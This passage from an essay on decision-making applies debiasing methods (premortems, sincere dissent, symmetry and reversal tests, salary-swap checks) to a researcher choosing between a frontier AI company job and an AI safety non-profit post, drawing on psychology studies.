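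They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to feel, once an outcome is known, that one knew it all along. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, learned how it had ended, and listed either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten found it difficult, and they thought the actual outcome was more inevitable than those who listed two did. They seem to have reasoned that if alternatives were so hard to think of, there couldn't be many. In a second experiment, everyone listed the same number, but some furrowed their brows while doing so, which makes a task feel harder. This also increased the bias.

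Mira should therefore ask herself for two or three reasons on each side. Nobody has established how many reasons it takes for the exercise to backfire, and the number must depend on how much a person knows about the subject. If more reasons come easily, she can write them down, but she should stop when it becomes a struggle. If she aimed for ten reasons against taking the job and got stuck after five, she might feel that the case against it was weak, even though five good reasons would be plenty and her target was simply too high.

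Someone who wants to leave can make the same mistake. An employee who is fed up with a company may try to be scrupulous by listing a dozen reasons to stay, think of only four, and resign with a clear conscience.

### The premortem

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, popularised the premortem in a 2007 article for managers. In his version, the leader of a project describes the plan to the team and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including things they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have shared them all, and the leader then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

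One person can adapt it to a job offer:

1. Write a date two years from now, and under it "I took the job, and it was a mistake."
2. Spend ten minutes writing how it happened, in the past tense, with particular events.
3. Mark every event that it would be possible to check or prevent now.
4. Check those events, and change the decision or the terms if necessary.
5. Do the same for turning the job down.

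Mira's account of taking the company's offer might read:

> My first project worked. The product team wanted a version that made the model better at long tasks, and building it took most of the next year. In March I sent the legal department a paper about a failure we had found, and I never got it back. By then I had stopped raising the release schedule in meetings, because people I liked were tired of hearing about it. I had also bought a flat that I could only afford on that salary.

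Her account of refusing might read:

> The companies gave the non-profit four days with each new model, and we mostly confirmed what they had already found. Two of my five colleagues left, and I spent the autumn writing grant applications. The person who took the company job published the study I had wanted to do. I admitted to myself that I had refused the job largely because I dreaded telling my friends.

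The two accounts include things she left out of her lists, such as the flat and the friends. She also has to describe her own behaviour, because she is a character in both stories. The accounts give her questions to ask now, too. She can ask the company how many papers its legal department has held back in the past year, and the non-profit how long it had with the last model it tested.

### Where the 30 per cent comes from

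People who recommend the premortem often say research shows that it works 30% better. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened increases people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. The Alliance for Decision Education's website changes this to a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes, which is lower than the 50% chance of guessing correctly at random between two answers.

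Both trace back to a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the experiment produced about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so if someone thought of thirteen reasons instead of ten, the extra three might be worthless. The result does support one detail of the procedure, having Mira write "it was a mistake" rather than "it might be a mistake".

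Collins describes a test of the premortem by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. The students then suggested improvements, and the premortem group's confidence rose the most.

That rebound could mislead Mira. The premortem is for improving a plan a team already means to carry out, and she hasn't decided yet. She could write down that the legal department buried her paper, tell herself she would insist on publishing, and feel better about the job than the facts justify. A solution should count only if somebody else has committed to it, for example if the company puts her right to publish in the contract.

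Lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, either. If the lockdown plan was sound, the students who lost the most confidence in it were the most mistaken. A 2016 study by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also describes, looked at the quality of the results. Teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked on a plan, based on a real project, to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams had found more risks that were both original and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at spotting serious problems that the original project team had missed.

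In *Improving Planning*, Peabody (2017) tested the premortem with 52 army cadets, whose teams planned and carried out six timed exercises. The cadets committed fewer fouls and were less fixated when they used a premortem than when they used a standard military method, and the premortem took no longer. This is better evidence than a drop in confidence because it concerns what people did afterwards.

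Most of these trials used teams, but Mira would be working alone. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports two small experiments about a university's response to a possible security breach. In the first, with 53 students, those who imagined failure lost more confidence in the plan than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task (an effect size of 0.81). The second, with 43 students, found no clear difference between doing a premortem alone and doing it in a group, but with so few people it could easily have missed one. Klein claims the method's main benefit is that it lets quiet team members say what they have been keeping to themselves, and a lone writer would not get that benefit.

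None of these trials involved choices participants were making about their own lives. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues do cite a 2000 study in which Newby-Clark and colleagues had people imagine pessimistic scenarios for their own tasks. The participants remained just as unreasonably optimistic about when they would finish. People can evidently write a convincing story of failure and then ignore it when making a prediction. This is why the third and fourth steps matter more than the story. Once Mira has phoned the non-profit and learned that it had four days with the last model, she will find that harder to ignore than a story she made up.

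### Asking somebody else to attack the decision

When Mira considers the opposite, she is arguing against herself, and she may do it badly. Organisations sometimes appoint a red team, a group whose job is to attack a plan before an enemy or a competitor does. Mira could similarly ask a friend to argue against whichever option she prefers.

Whether the friend sincerely disagrees makes a difference. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one person really disagreed with the majority with groups in which someone was assigned to disagree. They tried three kinds of assigned dissenter, including one known to believe the assigned position. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better thinking in the rest of the group than any of the assigned ones.

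In a related paper from the same year, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth and colleagues reported that an assigned dissenter could even lead people to think of more support for the view they already held. A plausible explanation is that people who know the dissenter is playing a role can answer the objections without wondering whether they are true, and then feel that their view has survived a test.

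These groups were discussing problems the researchers had given them, and hearing someone else play a part is different from writing one's own list. Listing the strong points of their opponent's case helped the business students in the mock lawsuit, even though they didn't sincerely believe in that case. But the finding is still a reason for Mira to ask someone who really thinks she should turn the job down, because a friend who thinks she should take it will probably argue against it half-heartedly.

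She would do better to find two people who have thought about the question, one who actually believes she should refuse and one who believes she should accept. The first is easy to find at a non-profit, but for the second she might have to write to one of the company's researchers whose judgement she respects. She should ask each for their two best reasons and write these down before replying, because once she starts to answer she will be defending her case again.

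## Judging the argument as if someone else had made it

If Mira can't find a sincere opponent, she can still imagine her argument coming from somebody she doesn't want to agree with. In the symmetry test, people rewrite a justification so that a different person, company or industry gives it, then ask whether it still convinces them. This changes only who makes the argument, whereas Lord and colleagues had people imagine the same study with the opposite result.

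1. Write the justification in a few sentences, leaving out all names and any mention of AI.
2. Put in a rival company, then an industry with a bad reputation, such as tobacco, arms or factory farming.
3. Decide whether the new version is convincing, if possible before rereading the original.
4. If it isn't, name the difference between the two cases that makes the original better.
5. Check that the difference is real, and that it would still seem important in a case where it led to an unwelcome conclusion.

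The last step is necessary because anyone can find some difference between two cases. Suppose Mira says her future colleagues, unlike people in tobacco, are thoughtful and worry about doing harm. If she has never excused a harmful business because its staff were thoughtful, she has probably invented this difference just for this case.

The order of the steps matters too. In *The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009), students judged whether it was right to throw a man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. Politically liberal students approved more when the man's name was Chip Ellsworth III than when it was Tyrone Payton, although 87% of students in a separate survey said that a victim's race shouldn't matter. When liberals read both versions in turn, the name affected their first answer, and they stuck to that answer for the second. Mira has already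 approved her own argument, so she might approve the rewritten one just to be consistent. She can avoid this by showing each version to a different friend.

### The cigarette chemist

Part of Mira's case for the company is that if she refuses, the job will go to someone who worries less. A chemist with an offer from a cigarette company could write:

> The company will develop this cigarette whether or not I work on it. If I say no, it will hire a chemist who cares less about smokers. If I take the job, I can push for a safer product and see data that no university can get.

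Mira isn't convinced, because the chemist doesn't know who else would take the job, and a cigarette that seems safer might sell better. Low-tar cigarettes did reassure smokers, but they didn't make smoking much safer, partly because people inhaled more deeply. Both objections apply to Mira too. She hasn't met the runner-up, and her research would help the company sell its models.

Mira may have invented her careless replacement, which is easy to do because nobody can check what would have happened. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* describes a 2024 article in which Effron, Epstude and Roese argue that imagined alternatives may suit motivated reasoning better than facts, since facts take work to collect. After the 2020 American election, for example, many Republicans thought the pandemic would have been going much better under Trump, and Democrats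 thought it would have been much worse without Biden.

She can still rightly point out that AI could do a great deal of good, like the risky medicines she accepts, while cigarettes do very little. That difference supports developing AI, but it doesn't make her replacement any more careless. Another relevant difference is that the chemist would develop the product, while Mira would study how it fails. A fairer comparison is a toxicologist whom the cigarette company hires to measure the poisons in its smoke. That job is easier to defend if the toxicologist can publish the results and somebody acts on them. Mira's case therefore depends much more on her right to publish than on who the runner-up is.

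### Each company as the careful one

Another common justification is that a company must lead because it is the most careful. Bengio writes that each American company believes it must reach self-improving AI before the others and claims that only it will deploy the technology morally. He is a critic summarising his opponents' views without quoting them. But if staff at several companies do think this, they could all make the same argument by changing only the company's name.

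If three companies each claim to be the most careful, at least two are wrong, and Mira learns very little by hearing the claim from her future colleagues. Suppose she starts by giving each company a one in three chance of being the most careful. If nine in ten employees at the most careful company would make the claim, and eight in ten at the other two would, hearing it from one employee raises her estimate for that employee's company from 33% to only 36%.

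Better evidence would be something a careless company couldn't easily produce. For example, a company might have held back a finished model, and lost sales, because of a problem that its rivals' released models also had. Outside testers might have run the same tests on every company's models. Mira could also ask researchers at each company which other company is the most careful. If they mostly name the same one, that is much stronger evidence than its own staff's opinion, because they have no reason to flatter a competitor. She should decide what to look for before she looks, or she may settle on whichever measure favours the company that made her an offer.

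Even then, the most careful company may not be careful enough. Bengio thinks none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. Somebody who wants the most careful company to lead also has to show that its lead would make the others safer, or at least wouldn't make them hurry.

The argument that the United States must build advanced AI before China does has the same form, and a Chinese researcher could write it with the countries swapped. There may be a good reason to prefer one country's lead, but whoever makes the argument has to give that reason.

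### Evidence that people judge themselves differently

The symmetry test assumes that people are easier on themselves than on others. In 2007 the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno let participants divide an easy task and a hard one between themselves and somebody else, either by chance or by their own choice. According to Northeastern University, about 88% took the easy task, and they judged this much more mildly than other participants judged a stranger who did the same. Northeastern University (2008) reported that this leniency disappeared in a later experiment when participants had less mental capacity to spare. Valdesolo and DeSteno concluded that people are as sensitive to their own unfairness as to anyone else's until they reason it away.

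However, the original experiment had only 76 participants, and a larger one did not reproduce its results. In *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*, Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) gave 610 Americans a similar choice between eight minutes of picture puzzles and 20 minutes of hard logic problems. They also had everyone estimate the number of dots on a screen, then randomly divided them into “overestimators” and “underestimators”. Excluding those who took the hard task themselves, participants generally thought members of the other group had been about as fair as they had. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry *Moral Hypocrisy*.

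Robertson and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 606 Democrats and Republicans, who did judge members of the other party to be less fair than members of their own. People who work at rival AI companies, or who campaign against those companies, are probably more like political parties than like groups based on dot-counting. If so, imagining that the argument came from a rival company may expose more bias than imagining that it came from a stranger. But the participants were judging a past decision about who had to do some logic problems, while Mira is deciding where to spend several years.

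### Writing about oneself in the third person

Mira can also keep the facts the same and imagine that a friend is in her position. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) asked 104 students in relationships to imagine that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had been unfaithful. The students answered questions about what more they needed to know, whether they looked for a compromise, how much they considered the other people involved, and how many ways things could turn out. Students who imagined their friend's situation scored considerably higher on what the paper calls wise reasoning.

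In a second experiment, with 120 students, some practiced what psychologists call self-distancing, thinking about their own situation using their own name and "he" or "she" instead of "I". These students reasoned roughly as wisely as those thinking about a friend. The effect was weaker in a third experiment, in which 469 adults imagined a betrayal by a friend or relative. Self-distancing accounted for 1.5% of the variation in the adults' scores, compared with about 6% among the students.

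Mira can try this in ten minutes by writing, for example, "Mira heard about the salary on Monday, and by Thursday she had three reasons to accept. What would she need to find out before she could trust them?" She would be going well beyond the evidence, though, because the participants only imagined their problems and made no decisions. Grossmann and Kross also measured how the participants reasoned, not whether they reached a good answer. A willingness to compromise is useful after a quarrel, but it could lead Mira to accept a job she ought to refuse.

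### Not knowing who one will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing the rules of a society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing one's place in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman turned the idea into an exercise in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019). Participants first decided what they would selfishly want if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected, then judged the ordinary version of the problem.

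In one of the problems, described in Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), Americans chose whether a real donation of 200 dollars should go to a charity that could cure two people of blindness in India or to one that could cure a single person in the United States. Those who had first imagined having a two in three chance of being one of the Indians and a one in three chance of being the American were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

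A later experiment tested self-interest more directly. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked participants whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old had arrived moments earlier. Among participants aged 60 or over, 62% of those who had first imagined an equal chance of being either patient said yes, compared with 33% of those who had not. The exercise made little difference to people under 31. Only 37 older participants did the exercise, so the true figure for that group could be anywhere from about 46% to 76%.

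Simply thinking about odds, or about other people, doesn't seem to explain the effect. An earlier experiment asked whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save nine pedestrians. Participants who first imagined a nine in ten chance of being the passenger were less willing to sacrifice the passenger than those who first imagined an equal chance of being any of the ten people. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, put more weight on whether people can see the situation from each party's perspective.

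None of these participants was giving up a salary, but Mira can still do the exercise. If everyone alive bears the risk from AI, she has about a one in eight billion chance of turning out to be Mira, so the 370,000 dollars barely matter to the decision. She still has to work out which job would reduce the risk more, and the veil doesn't help her with that. It also favours whatever helps the most people, so it won't persuade someone who thinks contributing to a dangerous project is wrong whatever the total benefit.

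### When the comparison is unfair

The main objection to the symmetry test is that no two cases are alike, and a bad analogy can make a sound argument look absurd. People may also drop a good distinction because they can't explain it. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren and Bazerman, 2017) describes an experiment with 300 people and two versions of a runaway boxcar dilemma. In one, flipping a switch sends the boxcar down a side track, where it kills one worker instead of three. In the other, the switch drops a man in front of the boxcar, which kills him but saves five. Among people who saw only one version, 75.5% would divert the boxcar and 41% would drop the man.

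Another group considered both situations happening at once, with time to flip only one switch. In this group, 45% chose to drop the man, 18% chose to divert the boxcar and 37% chose to do nothing. The extra option was bound to reduce support for diverting, but support for dropping the man did not fall. Many philosophers think it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Most people's answers fitted this view when the cases were presented separately, but few people chose the option it favours when they had to compare the cases. Earlier research had found that very few people can put this distinction into words.

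Mira shouldn't give up her argument just because it sounds bad coming from a chemist and she can't immediately say why hers is better. She can take a few days to look for a difference. If she still can't find one, she should trust the argument less.

She should also try an industry she likes, because the choice of industry can bias the result. For example, almost any argument sounds worse from a tobacco company. Eriksson, Simpson and Strimling (2019), in *Political double standards in reliance on moral foundations*, found that conservatives considered the same moral principle more relevant when corporations were the victims than when they were the perpetrators. Liberals showed the same pattern with groups they liked.

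Most people would find it reasonable for an engineer joining an aircraft manufacturer's safety team to say "if I refuse, they'll hire someone less careful". That may be because regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft and independent investigators publish what they learn from crashes. If so, Mira should find out who outside the AI company could stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

### The interests of those who refuse or criticise

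People who refuse these jobs, or criticise those who take them, also have interests to protect. In one online exchange about pay at a safety non-profit, one person dismissed an essay by an AI start-up's founders because their business depended on its conclusion. Another replied that the same objection applied to the non-profit, which paid its best-known researcher 600,000 dollars a year and would probably lose its donations if its leaders announced that the risk of extinction was very low.

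Others answered that the non-profit's researchers could earn as much elsewhere, while a founder of the start-up might become a billionaire. That difference is real, but it applies only to people whom an AI company or another well-paying employer would hire. Someone without that option loses no salary by condemning the companies, and may gain a job or an audience.

One of the start-up's founders said he had held his views before he stood to profit from them. A commenter thought similar evidence supported the non-profit's researcher, who said he had already changed the organisation's mission twice. An early record of holding a view should count equally for both, but it is only a partial defence, because a person can come to a view honestly and then keep it for the income or to avoid admitting a mistake.

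Bengio's argument deserves the same scrutiny. He rejects each company's claim to be the one that would use AI morally, but he also presents LawZero as safer because it has no shareholders and is outside the companies' race. Canada and Germany have committed more than 200 million dollars to its work, and he plans to raise billions more. The lack of shareholders is a real difference that anyone can check. But OpenAI also began as a non-profit, so having no shareholders can't be enough on its own to make LawZero safer.

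Mira's other offer could bias her just as much. The non-profit can pay her 180,000 dollars only while its funders believe that AI models need outside testing, and her friends would think better of her for choosing it. If she refuses the company because safety work on a company's payroll is "just for show", she should ask whether the same is true of the aircraft engineer's work. If she thinks it isn't, she needs to say what is different about AI companies, and then check whether that is true of the one that made her the offer.

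## The reversal test for someone already in the job

Suppose Mira took the company's offer and has now worked there for two years. Staying is now the default, which could make it look better than it is. Status quo bias, the preference for the present state of things because it is the present state, can keep people in jobs they wouldn't apply for today. It could equally keep someone at a non-profit when they would do more good inside a company.

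### How strongly people favour what they already have

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of made-up decisions. Some students read a version in which all the options were new, and others read a version in which they already had one of them. In a question about four college jobs, 52% chose the job on the East Coast when all four were new offers. When it was their current job, 65% kept it, and when they would have had to leave another job for it, only 29% chose it. Only 20 students saw it as their current job, so the 65% is a rough figure. Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that making one of two equally popular options the status quo would raise its share from 50% to 59%.

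The students' answers had no real consequences, but the same pattern appeared when Harvard employees chose health insurance. Harvard added several plans during the 1980s. Among employees aged 21 to 31, 27% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the old standard plan in 1986, compared with 6% of those who had just enrolled. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 50% and 25%. In most years, fewer than 4% of employees switched plans.

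Some of them may have had a good reason to stay, such as keeping their doctor. But 466 people did switch in one year, when the insurer behind the standard plan introduced a cheaper version. Mira might similarly find it easy to change teams within the company and hard to consider leaving, regardless of which would do more good.

When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained the bias to the students, most accepted that people in general had it but slightly doubted that they did themselves. The researchers saw no obvious remedy beyond weighing all the options evenly, and the experiments on the death penalty suggest that just trying to be fair achieves little.

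Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias in three, including the one about jobs, with effect sizes from 0.27 to 0.75 depending on the job. They found little or none in a question about the colour of a new car, perhaps because people know which colours they like and switching cost nothing. In the jobs question, participants may have imagined having to move house and make new friends, though the question didn't mention this. If so, some of what looks like bias was a sensible reluctance to do either. The participants also only imagined having the job, while Mira has spent two years getting used to hers.

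### The two tests

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) is about whether it would be good to raise human intelligence by a safe medical treatment. Many people expect the consequences to be bad overall. Most of them would presumably also object to lowering intelligence. Together, these views imply that people now happen to have about the right amount.

Bostrom and Ord turned this into a general procedure. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall, they should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord argue that a quantity can usually take many values, and very few of them are better than the values on both sides, so it would be a coincidence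 if the present value were one of those few.

People can pass the test by wanting a change in the opposite direction. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass, because he objects to parents choosing their children's genes but also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children.

The double reversal test starts with a hypothetical case in which a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will slowly become more intelligent than they were at the start. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to stop this. Anyone who agrees is admitting that higher intelligence would be better,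 and so has a strong reason to support the therapy even if the water had never been poisoned.

### Mira after two years

Bostrom and Ord mention that people can use the reversal test for their own personal decisions. For a job, it could go like this:

1. Ask "If I were outside today, with what I now know, would I apply for this job?" and write down the answer.
2. Choose something about the job that could go up or down a little, such as the share of time spent making models more capable, or how cautious the employer is.
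3. Decide whether a little more of it would be better, and then whether a little less would be.
4. If both seem worse, explain why the present level is the best one. If one seems better, ask for it or look for an employer who offers it.
5. Imagine losing the job and then getting the chance to return.

Mira answers the first question by saying she would apply for the job the company advertised, but not for the one she has now. She expected to spend about 10% of her time making the models more capable, and she now spends 40%. Even if she had been willing to apply for her current job, that would not have shown that her reasons for staying were good, because an outsider might apply for the salary. The question only removes the advantage the job has because it is already hers.

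She then considers the 40% of her time that goes to product work. At 60%, she would have too little time for safety research. At 20%, she thinks, the product team would stop listening to her. Both seem worse than 40%, but nobody chose that figure. It rose gradually because the product team kept asking for help, and she had been just as comfortable with 10%. The team also listens to a colleague who spends 20% of his time on product work. She can't explain why 40% is best, so she asks her manager to reduce it. She may be able to fix the problem without leaving.

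She can do the same for her employer's caution. Suppose the company tested each new model for six weeks when she joined and now tests it for four. Two years ago she told her friends that six weeks was a sensible balance between care and speed, and now she says the same about four. If she thinks five weeks would be too slow and three would be reckless, she needs a reason she didn't invent after the company changed its schedule. If she thinks five would be better, she could argue for it, or find out whether a more cautious company would hire her.

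Someone at a non-profit could ask whether it should work more closely with the companies or keep more distance from them. If they think either change would be a mistake, they also need to explain why the current distance is right.

A double reversal for Mira can closely follow the poisoned water example. Suppose a new project is about to raise her share from 40% to 60%, and her manager keeps it at 40% by reserving one day a week for safety research. The company later cancels the project, so her share will fall to 20% if the reserved day stays. If she wouldn't ask her manager to take the day away, she evidently prefers 20% to 40% and has a good reason to ask for a reserved day now.

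She can also apply the test to the whole job by imagining that the company closes her office and lays everyone off, and that the non-profit offers her a post. Before she accepts, the company reopens the office and offers her the old job back on the same terms, so she would have to start again at either place. If she would choose the non-profit, she stays at the company today out of habit or to avoid the trouble of leaving. If she would go back, habit is probably not the reason she stays, though the salary still could be. The imagined closure should have an impersonal cause, such as an expired lease, because resentment at being fired might otherwise stop her from going back.

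If Mira had joined the non-profit instead, she could imagine that it ran out of money and then found a new funder just as the company made her another offer.

### Good reasons for staying, and how much they excuse

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the challenge, for example by pointing to transition costs. In their example, making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit but would mean changing clothes, buildings and vehicles. A person could reasonably oppose that and also oppose making everyone shorter. But they warn that it is easy to exaggerate such costs, which people bear only once, while the benefits of a change may be permanent.

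Mira can estimate how long it would take to make up for the work she would lose by moving. Suppose she expects to lose three months of useful work and then do 10% more good each month at the non-profit. She would make up the loss after 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 months. That loss would justify staying in her current job if she expected to work at the non-profit for only two years, but not if she expected to work there for five. She can check the three-month estimate by asking people who have made a similar move how long they took to settle in. She should list any lost pay separately. It may be a good reason to stay, but it affects her own life, so she shouldn't count it as a loss to safety.

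Another possible reply is that change is risky. Bostrom and Ord point out that a change can also turn out better than expected. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, are larger than the possible gains. Suppose Mira counts the good she does now as 100. At the non-profit she expects to do 130 if things go well, but only 60 if it loses its funding, which she thinks is 30% likely. On average that comes to 0.7 × 130 + 0.3 × 60 = 109, so the risk doesn't justify staying. It would if the chance of losing the funding were above 43%. And if the company might disband her team, 100 is too high a figure for her present job.

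A quantity may also be at a good level because something has already adjusted it. Bostrom and Ord give the example of evolution, which has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. But they add that evolution favours reproduction, not well-being, and that people no longer live as their ancestors did. If Mira and her manager had tried 20% and 60% and settled on 40% because her safety research went best, she could defend that figure. But if the company settled on 40% because it sold more that way, its choice is no evidence that 40% is good for safety.

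Their replies leave out promises because they consider only consequences, not duties. But if Mira promised a colleague to finish a joint study by June, she has a reason to stay until then, unless the colleague releases her. So that a promise doesn't become an excuse to stay indefinitely, she should write down whom she made it to, what she promised and when it ends. A general feeling of loyalty to the team has no end date, and she could use it to put off leaving every year. The same check applies to someone who has told friends that they would never work for a frontier company. If those friends aren't relying on it, it may be less a promise than a position that would be embarrassing to give up.

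### Objections to the test

Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord should modify their description of the test and be clearer about what a person who fails it has to prove. He also thinks they missed one way of meeting the challenge, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they claim.

Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is weaker for large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best value. This seriously limits the test for Mira, because moving to the non-profit would change her pay, colleagues, access to models and influence all at once, not move her a small step along a single scale. She could consistently reject both the non-profit and a much more reckless company. The test suits smaller questions, such as how much product work she does. For the decision to leave, the imaginary layoff is more useful, although it adapts their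 idea more loosely.

It would be a coincidence if an unplanned 40% were ideal, but people choose many features of their jobs on purpose. If Mira turned down several posts because they involved too much or too little product work, it would be much less surprising that the one she took had about the right amount.

Bostrom and Ord support the reversal test with arguments and thought experiments, but they report no experiment in which people used it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured status quo bias, as did Xiao and colleagues, but neither team tried the test as a cure for it. Mira should therefore treat the test as an untested remedy. It takes little effort and can give her something specific to ask her manager for, but she has no figures on how often it would change a biased person's mind.

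### People who let a coin decide

For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) set up a website where people struggling with a real decision, such as whether to quit their job, could toss a virtual coin. For most questions, heads meant making a change and tails meant leaving things as they were. He analysed 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, and sent people surveys two and six months later. Because the coin was random, any difference between the heads and tails groups should be due to the coin.

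Six months after the toss, people who got heads on the job question were 7 percentage points more likely to have quit than those who got tails. They were also happier on average, by about 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Levitt assumed that the coin affected happiness only by changing people's decisions. If so, the whole difference came from the 7 in every 100 who quit because of the coin, and quitting made them 0.36 ÷ 0.07, or about 5.2 points, happier.

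That would be an enormous improvement, but the estimate is very imprecise. The plausible range is about 0.7 to 9.7 points, and almost no one could gain 9.7 points on a ten-point scale. For all the important decisions together, including ending relationships and going back to school, the estimate was 2.2 points, with a range of about 0.9 to 3.4. After two months, the study couldn't show that quitting a job had made people happier or less happy.

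The participants were also unusual. Levitt found most of them through Freakonomics, his popular economics brand, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. He asked for people who were having difficulty deciding and were willing to consult a coin. The result provides little evidence about someone who is fairly sure they should stay, and none about whether quitting made people more useful to others.

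Levitt relied largely on what participants told him. He received only 8,159 surveys at six months, partly because the study ended before some were due. He could check some of the answers because about 30% of participants had named a friend or relative he could also survey. According to these friends, people who had followed the coin on an important decision were more likely to return the six-month survey than people who had ignored it (75% against 68%). Levitt calculated that this difference could explain 25 to 30% of the coin's apparent effect on important decisions at six months. The friends' reports of participants' happiness broadly matched the participants' own, but too few friends replied to confirm that the changes had caused the happiness.

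*Randomised experiment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes from a study that people who are genuinely unsure whether to quit their job probably should. That may be reasonable advice for someone who mainly wants to be happier, but Mira wants to know where she would reduce the risk from AI the most, which the study didn't measure. The advice also favours change of any kind, so an undecided researcher at the non-profit who followed it would quit to accept an offer from a frontier company.

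## Asking whether the argument would persuade at lower pay

When Mira was choosing between her two offers, the company's was worth $370,000 a year more. She can test how much her case for the company depends on that difference by imagining that the two offers were worth the same.

1. Write out the case for the better-paid job, with a probability for each claim it rests on.
2. Keep the job, the team and the expected good exactly as they are, but cut the pay to that of the best alternative.
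3. Decide whether to take the job on those terms.
4. Go back to the probabilities and ask whether any of them now looks wrong.
5. Swap the two salaries and repeat steps 3 and 4.

The imagined pay should match the alternative's pay, not fall below it. If Mira imagined the company paying 100,000 dollars, she would have a financial reason to prefer the non-profit, and the test would be biased toward it.

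Swapping the salaries tests the case for refusing. If the non-profit paid 550,000 dollars and the company 180,000, Mira would probably distrust the claim that safety work inside a company is "just for show", because it would be convenient to believe. Her friends already make it convenient to believe at the current salaries.

### Wanting the money and being misled by it

At equal pay, Mira finds that she would probably choose the non-profit. This doesn't yet show that she has been rationalizing, because she may want the money, for a flat or for her parents' care, and openly count it as a reason. Someone who thinks two jobs would do about as much good, and picks the one that pays three times as much, has made no mistake about AI. Other people may find that a poor reason for taking a job that could contribute to a catastrophe, but they would be disagreeing with her values.

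Step 4 checks whether pay has inflated Mira's estimate. She estimated an 80% chance that she would reduce the risk more at the company. Her salary has no bearing on whether the legal department holds back papers or how good the runner-up is, so her estimate should be the same at the lower salary of 180,000 dollars. If 60% seems more accurate at that salary, she was probably rationalizing. She might still take the job, because 60% is more than half, but she would have more reason to check the claims behind the estimate.

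Pay can occasionally be evidence of how a company regards safety, since a company that pays $550,000 for a safety researcher may be more likely to listen to one. Mira can check whether the company pays its product engineers just as much. If it does, her salary is only weak evidence of that. If she still thinks the pay is informative, she should write that down as a separate claim with its own probability, so that it doesn't raise her other estimates without her noticing.

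### How stakes change what people believe

Babcock and colleagues report that in a series of experiments with the mock lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, the motorcyclists expected awards almost twice as large as the drivers did. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) changed the order of events to find out when this bias arises. One group learned their side before reading the evidence. The other group learned their side only after they had read the evidence, predicted the judge's award and said what a neutral person would consider fair.

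The stakes were small. According to David Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the exchange rate was one real dollar for every 10,000 in the lawsuit, with another dollar for predicting the award to within 5,000. Even so, people who learned their side first disagreed more about the award and were less likely to settle. Once the researchers allowed for the difference in predictions, learning their side first no longer seemed to affect whether people settled, which suggests that the biased predictions prevented settlements.

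A likely explanation is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an honest estimate they have already made. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this research, concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. More information doesn't necessarily help. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), giving negotiators more background about a dispute made their ideas of a fair outcome more self-serving. Mira has read a great deal about the company since she got the offer, but she shouldn't assume that this has made her fairer.

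Paid advice is closer to her situation, because advisers weigh their own gain against someone else's interests. In experiments for *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) paid advisers a commission that depended on which of two investments they recommended to a client. Advisers were more likely to be biased if they learned about the commission before evaluating the investments rather than afterwards.

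Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, put numbers on this with a simple game. An adviser chose between two gambles for a client who knew nothing about either:

- The first gamble paid 2 dollars with probability 0.6.
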